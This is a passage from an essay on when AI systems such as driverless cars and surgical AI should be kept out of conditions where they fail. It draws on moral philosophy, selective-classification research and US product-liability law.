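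Another reply keeps the distinction. Pushing the boulder endangers someone it would otherwise have missed, but a driverless car in heavy rain replaces a more dangerous car and so lowers a pedestrian's risk. Charlotte Unruh, responding to a puzzle about the distant effects of our actions, makes the answer depend on whether an action raises anyone's risk, as judged beforehand. If doing harm is harder to justify only when the action raises someone's risk, using a driverless car needs extra justification where human drivers are safer, but not in heavy rain. This condition is strict, since a system can lower the average risk and still raise it for some people.

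Who withdraws the service may matter too. Jeff McMahan argues that someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they provided it themselves and it either needs their continuing effort or isn't yet working. A company that takes its own self-driving cars off the road seems to meet these conditions. A regulator that bans them removes a protection someone else provided, which on McMahan's account is closer to doing harm. A regulator therefore can't assume that a ban is the cautious choice where human drivers are more dangerous.

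The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is harder to apply to harm already set in motion. Suppose a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the person who drinks from it each afternoon. Jason Hanna argues that she must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so staying silent is worse than failing to help. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink, so staying silent is not as bad as killing. A company that discovers a failure in cars it has already sold is in a similar position, though it meant no harm. Its duty to warn drivers or restrict the software is stronger than a bystander's duty to help.

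It is unclear whether a driverless car can do harm in the moral sense. On the traditional view, a car isn't a moral agent, so it can no more violate someone's rights than lightning can. Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, nevertheless concludes that some constraint must apply, because a car shouldn't drive over a trapped pedestrian to get its passenger to a hospital, but the form of that constraint is unsettled. This uncertainty matters less for abstention, because people decide whether a fleet operates in fog.

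### The cost of waiting for better systems

The best-known warning against too much caution is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organization. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

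*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates deaths with and without automated vehicles. The model does not predict its inputs, so the user chooses how fast total driving grows, how quickly automated vehicles spread, and how they affect the demand for travel. The user also chooses how safe automated vehicles are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how the safety of other vehicles changes.

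RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios. In one, the vehicles arrive in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and become about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of miles after 40 years and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect vehicles arrive in 2040 and account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they have saved 580,000 lives by 2070.

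The result depends heavily on assuming that the vehicles need widespread use to improve quickly. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement was implausible without it, but Waymo's record suggests otherwise. Its cars achieved their low injury rate within 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. But that rate covers only surface streets and doesn't measure deaths, so it doesn't show that waiting would have been harmless.

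AI Futures' *On the Alleged Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that automated vehicles should be compared with the safest cars in the same price class, not the average vehicle. If they mainly replace newer, safer cars, releasing them early saves fewer lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and said he had no influence on its report.

Kalra and Groves's argument is about delaying the technology everywhere. It doesn't directly apply to keeping a system out of one condition, such as fog, because their comparison uses an average safety level and doesn't separate fog from clear weather. Excluding 2% of trips usually gives up only a small part of the benefit, and if people drive better than the system on those trips, excluding them prevents crashes from the first day.

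Abstaining can make an earlier launch possible. Suppose people have 100 crashes per million miles in all conditions, while a new system has 90 in most conditions but 290 in those that make up a tenth of driving. The system averages 110, so it is worse than people and fails the 10% test. If it abstains in the conditions where it does badly, it is 10% safer than people wherever it drives, and with people driving the rest, the overall rate falls to 91.

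The point about learning does apply to a single regime, because a system that never drives in fog may never get better at it. In the fog example, with 2,000 foggy trips a year, people would have four crashes a year, or 12 over three years. The AI would have eight in the first year. If engineers could use that experience to reduce crashes to one a year, its three-year total would be ten, two fewer than people would have. But if engineers could achieve the same improvement after two years of testing with specialists at the wheel, while people drove the passengers, the total would be nine, plus any crashes during testing. So the need to learn justifies exposing passengers only if there is no safer way to learn.

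Public reaction is another reason to avoid predictable crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe vehicle could halt the industry, and thought vehicles should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) similarly note in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would greatly reduce risk. People are probably least forgiving of a crash that the company expected and could have prevented.

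### When ignorance pays

If only known failures create a duty to abstain, a company can escape the duty by not looking for them. Suppose that testing its self-driving cars in different kinds of weather would cost $1 million and have a 30% chance of revealing a kind the cars would then have to avoid, losing the company $10 million in fares. Testing would cost $4 million on average, while not testing would cost nothing until a crash exposed the problem. Punitive damages for ignoring a known hazard could discourage testing further.

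Martinho, Herber and colleagues found in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* that driverless-car companies favored designs that minimize their liability. This suggests that the companies would respond to an incentive to avoid learning about failures, though it isn't evidence that they do avoid it. The incentive also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to look for weaknesses, and its rivals don't.

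In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who worries that his old ship may need expensive repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling the many voyages and storms it has survived. He sends it to sea full of emigrants, it sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. The shipowner's reasoning, like the package argument, used a good overall record to dismiss a particular weakness.

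Philosophers use the term *culpable ignorance* for not knowing something you should have found out. In a 1983 paper of that name, Holly Smith separates the failure to find something out from the harmful act that follows. For example, a doctor who hasn't kept up with medical journals might injure a patient with a treatment that a recent article showed to be dangerous. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading. Either way, the doctor should have read the article, and an operator should likewise look for the AI's failures.

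An operator can't test every combination of weather, light and road, so the effort it puts into finding weaknesses should be in proportion to the risk. Suppose a fleet makes 25 million trips a year and has a 10% chance of an undiscovered weakness as serious as the one in fog. That weakness would cause 1,000 extra crashes a year, so failing to look for it would cause an expected 100 extra crashes a year. In a trial with 25,000 trips a year, the expected number would be one every ten years. A company should therefore investigate much more thoroughly as its fleet grows.

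Investigation also requires good records, and gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from reliably finding every relevant crash in poor visibility. There is no evidence that the gaps were deliberate, but a company that chooses what its cars record also chooses what it can later find out, so poor records are a weak excuse for not knowing about a failure.

The obvious remedy is to judge operators by what a reasonable investigation would have found. A regulator could also require every operator to run the same tests, so that no company loses business to rivals because it looked harder for failures.

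### How much evidence makes a failure "known"?

The standard of proof should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse, even though the evidence had not changed, because a mistake could now kill him. Likewise, he thinks scientists should demand strong evidence before they accept a claim, but officials would be irrational to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof.

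In the fog example, suppose the company is unsure whether its cars have 400 crashes per 100,000 foggy trips or 100, while human drivers have 200. Abstaining prevents 200 crashes if the higher figure is right and adds 100 if the lower one is. Abstaining therefore reduces the expected number of crashes if the higher figure has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Suppose the company initially gives the higher crash rate a 10% chance of being right, and its cars then have six crashes on 2,000 foggy trips. Six crashes are about ten times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the chance rises to about 53% and the cars should stay out of fog. Yet six crashes wouldn't meet the usual statistical standard for showing that the cars are worse than people. We would expect human drivers to have four crashes on that many trips, and they would have six or more by chance about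 one time in five.

A lack of statistical proof that a system fails is especially weak reassurance about rare conditions. Hansson describes 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. The chemical causes about five more cases, but researchers couldn't distinguish that increase from chance. A driving system could have a real weakness that is just as hard to detect.

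Operators often have good evidence about their own system and almost none about the fallback, so they know that the system fails but not whether it should abstain. To minimize expected harm, they should act on their best estimate while they collect better data. If the two options seem about equally dangerous, someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would abstain. Abstaining becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates that the fallback is more dangerous.

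The evidence required also depends on how long the system would abstain. One well-documented failure may justify a pause of a few days, particularly if every car runs the same software, but a permanent exclusion needs better evidence about both the system and the fallback.

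## Is a better average fair to those on whom the failures fall?

Fog can endanger almost any traveller, so the crashes it causes affect people more or less at random. Other failures affect particular people. Software that misreads X-rays from patients with a rare bone condition will fail those patients each time they come in, however well it does with everyone else.

Suppose an old method of surgery kills 100 patients per million, while an AI system kills 20 per million among 99% of patients and 300 per million among the other 1%, who share some physical trait.

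| Policy | Deaths per million among the 99% | Deaths per million among the 1% | Deaths per million overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method for everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI for everyone | 20 | 300 | 22.8 |
| AI for the 99%, old method for the 1% | 20 | 100 | 20.8 |

Giving everyone the AI prevents 77% of the deaths but triples the risk for the 1%. If the AI abstains for the 1%, every patient gets the lowest risk available to them, so under the argument from avoidability, the hospital would have to arrange this wherever it can. The question is harder when the hospital can't tell who belongs to the 1%, or can protect them only by making someone else worse off.

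Suppose the hospital has to use one method for everyone. Before patients know which group they are in, each faces a risk of 22.8 per million with the AI and 100 per million with the old method, so all of them would choose the AI. Once they know, the 99% would still choose it, but the 1% would reject it.

The first choice assumes that people pick the option with the best odds. John Rawls thought that people choosing their society's basic institutions, without knowing their own place in it, should make the worst position as good as possible. By that rule they would keep the old method, under which people in the worst position face a risk of 100 in a million rather than 300. But James (2012) explains in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that Rawls had in mind choices that shape a whole life, such as whether a society permits slavery. An extra risk of 200 in a million seems too small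 to call for that much caution.

### Treatments that work differently in different patients

In 2020 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked on Twitter whether an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of cancer patients should be illegal when a human surgeon cures 80%. The researcher Kate Crawford replied that it matters who the other 10% are, because an AI trained mostly on white men might consistently do worse for women and Black people. Blunt (2022) argues in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* that the answer depends on how much the two surgeons' failures overlap.

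Suppose failure depends only on the severity of the cancer, and the human fails on the most severe 20% of cases and the AI on the most severe 10%. The human would also have failed every patient the AI fails, so having the AI abstain would save nobody. But suppose the AI fails on the 10% of tumors with unusual shapes, and the human on the smallest 20%. If size and shape are unrelated, both fail on only 2% of tumors. Sending large, oddly shaped tumors to the human and the rest to the AI would cure 98% of patients.

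The human figure is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may beat the AI on every kind of tumor. Each team does too few operations for anyone to learn much about which patients it fails. A single AI operating everywhere builds up one long record, so its weaknesses should be easier to find.

Blunt warns against assuming that the AI does worse for patients who were rare in its training data, or that human surgeons do better for them, because AI often picks up its biases from people. Hospitals need to compare results within each patient group, much as drug regulators do for some classes of patients.

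### Justifying a policy to each person

*Contractualism* is the view that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and small objections from many people don't add up to a large one.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of a technician who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. We should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

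An argument Scanlon made in 1982, quoted in Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), seems to favor the 1% on whom the failures fall. Scanlon considers a policy that would suit anyone with an equal chance of being in each person's position, and denies that this is enough to justify it. He says the people who do worst, whom he calls the Losers, can object if they end up very badly off and another policy would leave nobody nearly so badly off.

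Scanlon originally judged policies by their outcomes, so someone who dies can object to the death itself, not just to a small risk of it. The usual criticism is that this view, like a right against risk, would prohibit almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. His death is worse than any inconvenience other people would suffer without cars, so he could apparently reject any principle that allows driving.

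Judging by outcomes also gives the 1% little basis for a special complaint. Among 100 million patients, the AI kills 300 of the 1% and 1,980 of the rest, and victims in either group who would have survived under the old method have the same complaint. The old method also kills people who would have survived with the AI, so the strongest complaint against either policy is a death. When the strongest complaints are equal, Scanlon let the number of people affected decide, which favors the AI.

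Scanlon's first reply to the criticism was that a risky activity is acceptable if people take reasonable precautions. It is hard to see why that would satisfy someone who dies despite the precautions. Scanlon later favored judging people's prospects beforehand.

### Prospects or outcomes?

In 2015, Johann Frick used an example to defend judging a choice by the prospects it gives each person. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) discusses it. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die.

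We would choose the risky vaccine for a single child. Frick argues that we should also choose it for a million children, because we can tell each of them that it was in their own best interest. He rejects a third vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors can already name, although about as many children would die. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject whatever level such an approach allows. This objection matters less in the surgery example, where both methods carry a risk of the same harm.

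On Frick's view, the 1% have a strong complaint once they know which group they are in. The AI raises each of these patients' risk of death by 200 in a million, while the old method raises the risk for each person in the larger group by only 80 in a million. If the hospital must use one method for everyone, comparing one person's complaint with another's favors the old method. Per million patients, the old method would prevent 2 deaths in the smaller group but allow 79 more in the larger one, which is very hard to accept.

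Frick acknowledges a similar problem. Suppose a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or cut the risk of dying in an accident from 3% to 1% for each of 1,000 others. Comparing individual complaints favors the trapped miner, although about 20 others will probably die as a result. Frick replies that contractualism is only part of morality, and a much greater loss of life can outweigh it. Rüger thinks this is ad hoc, because someone who judges by outcomes could add the same exception. That may be true, but a view without any such exception would be worse.

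Scanlon's early objection to judging rules by people's prospects was that it might allow dangerous medical experiments on a few unwilling people chosen at random. Everyone's prospects might improve, since medicine would advance and few people would be chosen. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes Frick's answer, which is that each step must be justifiable to each person when it is taken. Experimenting on an unwilling subject fails that test. Using the AI on a patient whose scan has just shown that she belongs to the 1% would also fail it, if the old method is available. She might have accepted the AI before the scan, but the surgeon now knows that she is in that group.

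Sophia Reibetanz argued that judging a choice by each person's prospects can hide a harm that everyone knows is coming. In her example, a hundred laborers are about to work in a field that contains one mine. Only you can remove it, and doing so will give you pneumonia. If you leave it, it will injure one laborer, and the injury will be ten times as bad as your pneumonia. Each laborer has only a 1% chance of injury, equivalent to a tenth of a case of pneumonia, so your complaint seems the strongest. Reibetanz thought we should instead give the injury its full weight, because we know that someone will suffer it, even though we don't know who.

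Steuwer objects that too much then depends on certainty, since even a tiny chance that nobody is hurt would change the verdict. In the surgery example, if the AI treats a million of the 1%, some of them will almost certainly die. If it treats only 1,000, the chance that any of them will die is 26%, yet each patient's risk is the same. Steuwer suggests that people who judge by outcomes should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody will be harmed, so that the verdict no longer changes abruptly.

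Each person's complaint then still depends on how many others share the risk, and Frick regards this as a disguised way of adding people together. Rüger replies that a single person will suffer the whole injury, so this differs from adding up viewers' annoyance.

James Lenman tried to combine the two approaches. Such hybrids are motivated in part by a pair of cases from Frances Kamm. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if that saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but they would not let the city forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Lenman lets people object to an action after the event, but only in light of what the person acting could have known at the time. He also asks which aims the action is consistent with. Speeding is consistent with trying to hit nobody, but refusing to brake is not.

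James doubts that this can work, because what the agent could have known seems too weak a consideration to outweigh someone's death. But Lenman's account already discounts the death by how unlikely it was when the agent acted. His approach fits the surgery example well. A hospital can use the AI on everyone and still be trying to save each patient, except those it knows would be safer with the old method.

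### Fewer deaths or less risk for the worst off?

*Aggregation* means adding up harms and choosing the smallest total. *Priority* means giving extra weight to helping people who are worse off. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. People at low risk can account for most deaths because there are so many of them. When the AI is used for everyone, the 99% of patients at lower risk account for 19.8 of the 22.8 deaths per million patients.

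Suppose engineers can make only one improvement to the AI. Cutting the larger group's risk of death from 20 to 17 in a million would prevent about three deaths per million patients, and cutting the smaller group's from 300 to 100 in a million would prevent two. Aggregation favors the first improvement. Priority may favor the second. Comparing prospects person by person also favors the second, because it lowers the risk for each of the 1% by 200 in a million, while the first lowers it for each of the others by only 3 in a million. John concludes that judging prospects matches our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all of them.

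The number of people affected is harder to ignore in surgery than in the transmitter room, because both groups of patients have their lives at stake. In the transmitter room, missing the football was far less serious for any viewer than an electric shock.

### When nobody can identify the 1% in time

Suppose the trait that makes the AI dangerous is a gene, and no test can detect it before surgery. As far as anyone knows, each patient then faces a risk of 22.8 per million, and Frick's view allows the AI for everyone. Rüger finds it strange that ignorance should matter so much. He imagines that doctors identify the 1,000 children whom a vaccine will fail, then lose their names to a computer fault. Frick's view would now allow the vaccine, even though it will still fail the same children.

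Steuwer tries to fix this by asking whose fate is already settled. In one of his cases, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain gene. Each of 40 million people seems to face a trivial risk, but the person with the gene already faces certain death and can object to it now, even though nobody knows who that person is. If a random wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would have that complaint.

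In the surgery example, Steuwer's approach restores the full complaint of the 1%. Still, it is hard to believe that the hospital should return to the old method and let 77 more patients per million die. It is more reasonable to demand that the hospital look for a test that identifies the 1%. Frick's own defense of treating people whose status is unknown depends on the claim that there are justifiable limits to what we must spend on finding out.

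An imperfect test makes the choice harder. Suppose it detects 90% of the smaller group (1% of patients) and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, and the hospital uses the old method on everyone it flags. The smaller group's risk of death falls from 300 to 120 per million, but the larger group's rises from 20 to 24, and the overall rate rises from 22.8 to 25. Dropping the test would therefore mean fewer deaths, but giving priority to the smaller group favors keeping it if preventing a death there counts for more than 2.2 times as much as preventing one in the larger group.

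Retesting the flagged patients might avoid that choice. If the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the overall rate falls to 21.4 and the smaller group's risk is 138.

### Why a confidence threshold may not protect them

A hospital without a test might have the AI abstain whenever its confidence is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this can help least where a system is weakest, or even do harm. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lung in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss people who have the fluid but no tube, and they may be the ones still waiting for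 treatment.

The researchers trained models for average accuracy, then made them abstain more and more often. Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group on which each model had started out worst, the results were mixed:

- On photos of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair color, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On X-rays, pictures of birds and online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
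- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results. The worst groups would have done better if the models had given the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group.

The reason is that many of the errors in those groups were confident ones. Jones and colleagues define an answer's *margin* as the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If $F(t)$ is the share of a group's answers with a margin below $t$, the group's accuracy at a confidence threshold $\tau$ is

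$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group whose average margin is 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises that to 96%. In a group whose average margin is −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Overall accuracy can therefore rise steadily while one group has an inversion of the kind Doku describes.

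They also trained models to minimize the error on the worst group instead of the average error. Accuracy became more equal across groups, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. But this method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to. A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), repeats both the finding and the remedy.

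The models in the original study are now very old, so its numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism requires only that confident errors cluster in one group, which could still happen. An operator's subgroup tests should therefore measure how accurate the system is for each group at the chosen threshold and how often it abstains. In the bell-curve example, the system answers 52% of cases in the first group and 33% in the second. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of such differences for future work.

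### When the 1% are already disadvantaged

If the 1% are also poorer or sicker than other patients, their extra deaths count for more under priority. They may also have several complaints each. Suikkanen notes that Scanlon lets us add up one person's burdens, but not different people's. So a patient whose bank's software also misunderstands her speech has a stronger complaint than one failed only by the surgical AI.

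But groups that AI serves badly may also get worse treatment from people. Suppose the old method kills 400 per million of the 1% instead of 100. The AI, which kills 300 per million of them, is then safer for them, even though they go from being four times as likely to die as everyone else to 15 times as likely. If a hospital kept them on the old method because the AI seemed discriminatory, more of them would die. They could still fairly ask for a larger share of the effort to improve the AI.

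### When abstaining takes away a service

Leaving the 1% with the old method requires that method to remain available. If the other 99% switch to the AI, surgeons using the old method will treat 10,000 patients a year instead of a million. Some hospitals will stop offering it, and the remaining surgeons may get out of practice. If the old method's death rate rises above 300 per million, the 1% will be better off with the AI.

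Suppose keeping the old method safe and available would cost $20 million and prevent two deaths each year. That is $10 million per death prevented, far more than health services normally spend, so the hospital might reasonably decline to keep it. If patients with a fatal illness would then get no surgery when the AI abstained, abstaining would seriously harm the people it was meant to protect.

The hospital could instead tell the 1% about their risk and let them choose. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. In one of his examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay away. Critics imagine a case in which the warnings attract curious people and removing the waste in secret would injure fewer. Contractualists still favor the warnings, partly because people have reason not to want officials to hide information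 from them. By the same reasoning, the hospital shouldn't hide the AI's weakness from patients, even if it fears that some will choose badly.

However, having a choice doesn't always remove a person's complaint. Voorhoeve disputes Scanlon's view that it is enough to give someone opportunities that generally lead people to avoid harm. If the only surgeon who still uses the old method is 500 miles away, a patient who can't afford the trip hardly has a choice.

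### Bystanders who never agreed

Patients can at least refuse an operation. Suppose instead that the AI drives cars, and the 1% are pedestrians it often fails to detect, such as people in an unusual type of wheelchair. The same rates now measure their risk of being killed by a car. These pedestrians never agreed to the service, and a warning does little for them unless they stay at home.

Lack of consent is a weak objection for the 99% of people who don't use wheelchairs. They didn't consent to human drivers either, and the AI cuts their risk from 100 to 20 per million. The objection is stronger for wheelchair users, because the AI triples their risk and they may never ride in the cars.

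Contractualists discuss a similar case in which falling plane debris kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. Even before the accident, he could expect only risk from air travel and no benefit. The most promising reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that leaves people free to live as they choose, even if this puts others at slight risk. But a wheelchair user could accept that principle and still object to a risk that the company could cheaply remove, just as the highway worker in the closed lane could.

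A stricter rule would allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Running the cars everywhere breaks this rule. The company could come closer to meeting it by keeping the cars away from places where the wheelchairs are common, such as the streets around a rehabilitation hospital. It can't switch to a human driver each time a wheelchair appears, because the car doesn't detect them.

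The company could also compensate the people it injures. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging policies by people's prospects can't explain why victims of a socially useful risk are owed anything. Compensation still seems fair, because it makes those who gain from the cars share some of the victims' losses. But if the company knew about the problem and could have used another street, paying afterwards doesn't justify taking the risk.

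## What does the law require of a maker who knows of a hazard?

A company that learns its product fails in certain conditions may have to change the design, warn users, act on what it learns after the sale, or recall the product. Each duty has its own legal test, so a company can meet one and breach another. Most of these duties are older than modern AI, and courts have applied them to only a few automated systems.

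In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized it in 1998 in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which judges often follow but don't have to. The *Restatement* sorts defects into three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked part. A failure regime in software usually raises questions about design and warnings instead, because every copy has the same weakness.

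### The same system with an abstention rule

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the injured person must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident, not just criticize the design. Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft this requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. The requirement applies to most design claims but not all.

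When an AI has a known failure regime, the obvious alternative design is the same system with a rule against operating there. Such a rule is usually easier to prove feasible than a better sensor, because the company only has to switch off something it already makes. In the fog example, for every million trips, the rule passes 20,000 foggy trips to human drivers and prevents 40 crashes if people take over calmly. If each of those foggy trips costs the company $10, it pays $5,000 per crash prevented, which most juries would presumably consider reasonable.

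Under the Restatement's comments, an alternative that would have saved the injured person is not reasonable if it would create other dangers that are as large or larger. An abstention rule is therefore not a reasonable alternative if human drivers crash more than the AI in the same conditions, as in the heavy-rain case, or if rushed handovers cause more crashes than the rule prevents.

The test compares two versions of the same product, so evidence that the product is safer than human drivers doesn't show whether an inexpensive rule would have made it even safer.

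A robotaxi company that owns its cars sells rides rather than cars, so an injured passenger may have to sue it for negligence. A court would then ask whether a reasonable company would have sent the car into fog. That question probably leads to much the same comparison.

### When a warning isn't enough

Under Section 2(c), a product is defective if "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them leaves the product not reasonably safe. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, quotes this definition, finds it unclear, and supports a proposal by Henderson and Twerski that the injured person should have to identify a better warning. Identifying one would be easy when the conditions that cause failure are known ("Do not use in fog"), but proving that it would have changed what anyone did is harder.

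Under the Restatement's comments, a company that can reasonably design out a risk should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. In the standard example, *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tire on a slightly larger wheel, despite a label that warned against it, and the tire exploded. The court upheld the jury's finding of a design defect because a safer tire design was available.

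A warning is even less useful when the person at risk can't act on it. The owner of a car can decide not to use its automated steering in fog, but a pedestrian has no control over that decision.

### A vaccine with different risks for adults

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralyzed from the waist down. He sued the manufacturer, Wyeth.

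Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had announced that this type of vaccine seemed to cause polio in fewer than one case per million doses, almost all of them in adults. Natural polio was expected to paralyze about 7.6 per million people under 20 in 1962, but only 0.9 per million people over 20. An advisory committee therefore recommended limiting mass campaigns to children, while keeping the vaccine available to adults at high risk. This was an abstention rule. The vaccine was very valuable overall, but officials could identify in advance the group that would benefit least and face the most risk from it.

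The rule soon became less clear. In December 1962 a further report accepted vaccination of adults who fully recognized the risk, and especially recommended it for some, including parents of young children. Davis had young children, but nobody told him about the risk. Wyeth had described it on an insert in each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist running the clinic didn't read the insert, and the posters didn't mention the risk.

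Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to require a warning. Judge Merrill rejected this "purely statistical" approach in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968). A person has to be told of a known risk of death or major disability if it is large enough, relative to the benefit, to call for a real choice. Wyeth had no such duty when it began selling the vaccine, because nobody knew of the danger, but the duty arose once the danger became apparent.

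Merrill also distinguished risks confined to an identifiable group, such as people with an allergy, from risks where nobody can tell who is in danger. An identifiable group needs to hear that the product is unsuitable for them, while everyone needs to hear about the second kind of risk. Davis's case was of the second kind because doctors couldn't tell which adults would react badly. A known failure regime in an AI corresponds to the first kind of risk, and scattered errors correspond to the second.

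The court ordered a new trial. One judge dissented because Wyeth had informed the medical society in charge of the clinics, and the society had decided to go ahead. LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations* describes a 1974 case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which another appeals court adopted the majority's reasoning. The patient in that case caught polio after being vaccinated at a county clinic.

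The weakest part of the opinion is its arithmetic. Merrill wrote that Davis's risk of catching polio without the vaccine was about as great as his risk from the vaccine. Friedman criticizes this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?* The natural risk of 0.9 per million was for one year, while a vaccine can protect someone for many years. At that rate, the risk over 20 years would have been 18 per million. That is probably too high for Davis, since polio was declining and his area had very few cases, but the vaccine may still have been a good choice for him. The duty to warn can apply even when the product is a good choice, because it requires only that the person had a real choice to make.

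### Drugs that suit only some patients

Section 6(c) of the Restatement has a special rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Their design is defective only if reasonable healthcare providers who knew the risks and benefits wouldn't prescribe them to *any* class of patients. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Its design isn't defective under section 6(c) because it also effectively treats a complication of leprosy, a use US regulators approved in 1998 with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

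This rule lets a company sell a product that is harmful to most people, because it relies on doctors to give it only to those who benefit. The maker's main duty is to tell doctors who should not receive it. A similar rule might suit an AI that a radiologist chooses to use on some scans. It makes much less sense for a driverless car or for software that screens patients without a clinician, because nobody is there to exclude the cases the AI handles badly.

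Not every court accepts the rule, even for drugs. Nebraska's supreme court rejected it in 2000, partly because the rule treats drugs of very different value the same way. A cosmetic treatment with serious side effects could get the same protection as a cure for a deadly disease.

### Duties after the sale

Many failures come to light only after a product is in use. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller has to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would. Four conditions determine this:

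- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
- The risk is large enough to justify the trouble.

A company whose cars connect to the internet can message every owner within hours, so these conditions will often be met, whereas a company that sold lawnmowers ten years ago may not know who owns them. Not every state recognizes the duty, however.

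It is also easier to require a seller to warn people than to fix the product. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily starts a recall and carries it out carelessly. The rule was based on the assumption that recalls were expensive, so it seems outdated for a company that can switch off a feature overnight.

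Federal law goes further for motor vehicles. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the regulator, notify owners and fix it free of charge. The leading case on what counts as a defect is *United States v. General Motors*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1975. Some of the wheels on about 200,000 pickup trucks had broken, and GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with camper bodies.

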